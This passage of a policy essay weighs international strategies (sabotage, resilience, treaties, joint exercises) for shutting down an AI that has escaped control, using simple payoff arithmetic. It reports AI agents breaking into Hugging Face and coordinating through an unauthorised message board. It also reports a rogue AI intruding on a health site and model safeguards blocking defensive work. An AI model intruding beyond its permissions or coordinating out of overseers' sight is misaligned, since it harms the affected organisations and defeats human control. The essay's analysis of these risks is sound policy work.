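Once an AI had escaped, it would be too late to threaten its makers. Threats would not deter the AI, and wrecking the data centre that trained it would not affect copies elsewhere. The strategy could even make the emergency worse. If the United States and China had spent years preparing to sabotage each other's data centres, each would have more reason to blame the other for a runaway AI's damage. Two parts of the strategy would still be useful. Each side would know from inspections where many of the other's chips were, and Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest off-switches that the two governments could use together.

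### Preparing to survive the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose resilience instead. They discuss the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. They see serious danger if states believe that whoever gets there first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It would put avoiding disaster first and keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or restrict it.

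The model is the Cold War, when the superpowers made parts of their nuclear forces very hard to destroy. Submarines at sea could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had much to gain from launching one or much reason to fire first in a panic. The AI version would appeal to a government like Trump's because the United States could begin without China's consent, American companies could keep developing AI, and the money would be well spent even if AGI took decades to arrive.

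Resilience could also make a joint shutdown easier. If backup systems raised a country's payoff for shutting down alone from −5 to −1, the confidence it needed that its rival would also shut down would fall from 45% to 14%. But resilience would not persuade a government for which running alone is worth 12, because that government would be tempted to keep running even if it were sure its rival would shut down.

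Critics can object that resilience does not address the race to develop AI. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition makes developers cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. A country could spend heavily on backups and still face a system that got past them. Having backups might also lead the country to take the danger less seriously. If the same backups raised the payoff when neither country shuts down from 0 to 3, the confidence needed would rise back to 40%.

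A supporter of resilience could reply that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to slow down, so a strategy that depends on a slowdown protects nobody. Sarah Kreps even suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because most of the danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. But her argument depends on openness as much as speed, and openness is unlikely given the record on secrecy, so the case for resilience is stronger without her argument.

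After an escape, a resilient country would probably be in the best position at home, because it could disconnect its networks with less fear for its hospitals and water supply. Much would depend on which systems it had protected, since a data centre built to survive foreign sabotage, with its own power and spare connections, would also be harder to switch off if a rogue AI was running inside it. Resilience alone would not give American officials contacts in Beijing or Delhi, or a joint plan to propose.

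### Binding agreements before an emergency

Others want states to commit in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban the training of very capable AI, while other proposals involve much smaller steps. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Shang and Tan.

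An agreement on emergencies could improve the odds in several ways at once. Governments would argue about who shuts down what while they still had months to do it. They could prepare the checks, which would raise each side's confidence in the other. They could also attach a penalty to cheating. Take two governments for which running alone is worth 12, and suppose that breaking the agreement costs a country 3, perhaps in lost trade, whatever the other country does. Keeping running then pays 12p − 3, and shutting down is better if:

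15p − 5 > 12p − 3, so p > 2/3

A fairly small penalty has made cooperation possible where no amount of trust was enough before, but each government still needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most direct objection, arguing that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would secretly carry on because nobody could check. They write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." It is hard to see who would punish the United States or China for breaking one.

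But a moratorium asks governments to give up something they want, perhaps for good, while an emergency plan asks them to switch off machines for a few days when an AI is already attacking them. Inspectors can also confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can find secret research. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on dangerous weapons out of self-preservation. So their objection to a broad ban on dangerous AI is a good one, but it is weaker against an emergency plan. The plan's biggest problem may be starting negotiations, because each government fears that the other will use them to ask for something else. China, for example, has repeatedly raised chip controls in AI talks.

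Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies could start without a universal treaty by forming an "AI cartel". It would set standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or a mark that others can check. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. In an emergency, such marks could help officials tell which buildings they may inspect. But the cartel would leave out most countries, and the rogue AI could run in any of them.

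A prior agreement, if governments kept to it, would leave them best prepared to respond to an escape, with named officials, a list of buildings, tested equipment and a shared idea of what each side would do next. But if one government broke it in the first hour, the others would have lost time and possibly shut down alone. This is a good reason to combine an agreement with resilience, which limits the damage if a partner cheats. An agreement combines less well with sabotage, because a government would be reluctant to give its rival a list of targets.

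### What could change the incentives

Shared technical assessments could reduce disagreement over whether the danger is real, even if they don't fully persuade a sceptical government. If that government thinks running alone is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, the average is 8, and 71% confidence that the other side will cooperate is enough for it to cooperate too. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a forum where governments discuss it. The panel has already published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in which it reports that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

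A UN panel can use only the information that companies and governments give it. The planned American and Chinese talks on how each tests its advanced models could go further, because engineers from both countries might run the same test and compare results. They would still disagree about what a result meant, and neither country would want to include its most secret models. But if both teams saw a dangerous behaviour for themselves, that would be more convincing than repeated warnings from the other side's politicians.

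Helping weaker states could raise the chance that everyone takes part. Suppose eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are 95% reliable and the ninth is only 70% reliable because it lacks skilled engineers. All nine then comply 46% of the time. Raising the weakest to 95% increases this to 63%, whereas raising one of the others from 95% to 99% increases it only to 48%. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union through the Nunn-Lugar programme. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, after relations collapsed over Crimea.

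Help against a rogue AI might mean engineers, backup power or access to good defensive models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team when it tried to use them to fight off the July attack. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, thinks Washington should consider bringing even China under a protective umbrella for defensive uses of AI. Congress would be hard to persuade, since a model that finds a weakness in a power grid can also help to attack it. It would be safer to begin by giving others repaired software without the model that found the flaws. That would also partly answer Pakistan's complaint about technology denied in the name of safety.

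Joint exercises would show each government how the other was likely to behave. In June 2011, Russian, Polish and Turkish fighters practised intercepting an airliner that terrorists had supposedly hijacked. Officers tested how to pass a warning across the border and hand over the chase. NATO suspended this work in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. An AI exercise could start with retired officials and an invented company, so that neither side had to reveal its real data centres. If both sides repeatedly shut down at the agreed time, each would have more reason to trust the other than a promise could give. But the players might behave better in a game than their leaders would in a crisis, and each side would learn some of the other's weak points.

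An incident small enough to survive may do the most to persuade states to cooperate. DigiChina's experts describe a 2026 product release that seems to have changed minds in Beijing without a disaster. In April, Anthropic gave its new model Mythos only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. According to Lee, Chinese officials first dismissed this as hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later began to worry that American companies could build such tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. That worry gave them an interest in rules about misuse and crisis communication.

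Real incidents have had a more limited effect. By the Center on International Cooperation's count, 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting on the risk of losing control of AI on the same day that Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into the health statistics site. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel that week. But Kratsios had not changed his mind about global governance, and neither government promised to shut anything down.

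The SARS outbreak shows that an early scare can change the rules more than the incentives of local officials. The respiratory disease killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, after China had hidden the first outbreak for months. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization agreed to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. But when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, Chinese authorities were slow to share what they knew and reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues.

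An AI incident could also make rivals trust each other less. If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese hospital's computers and patients died, Chinese officials might take the danger of AI more seriously but trust the United States less. They would have less to gain from keeping their AI systems running while the United States shut its own down, but more reason to fear being the only ones to shut down. The two countries might therefore end up no closer to a joint shutdown.
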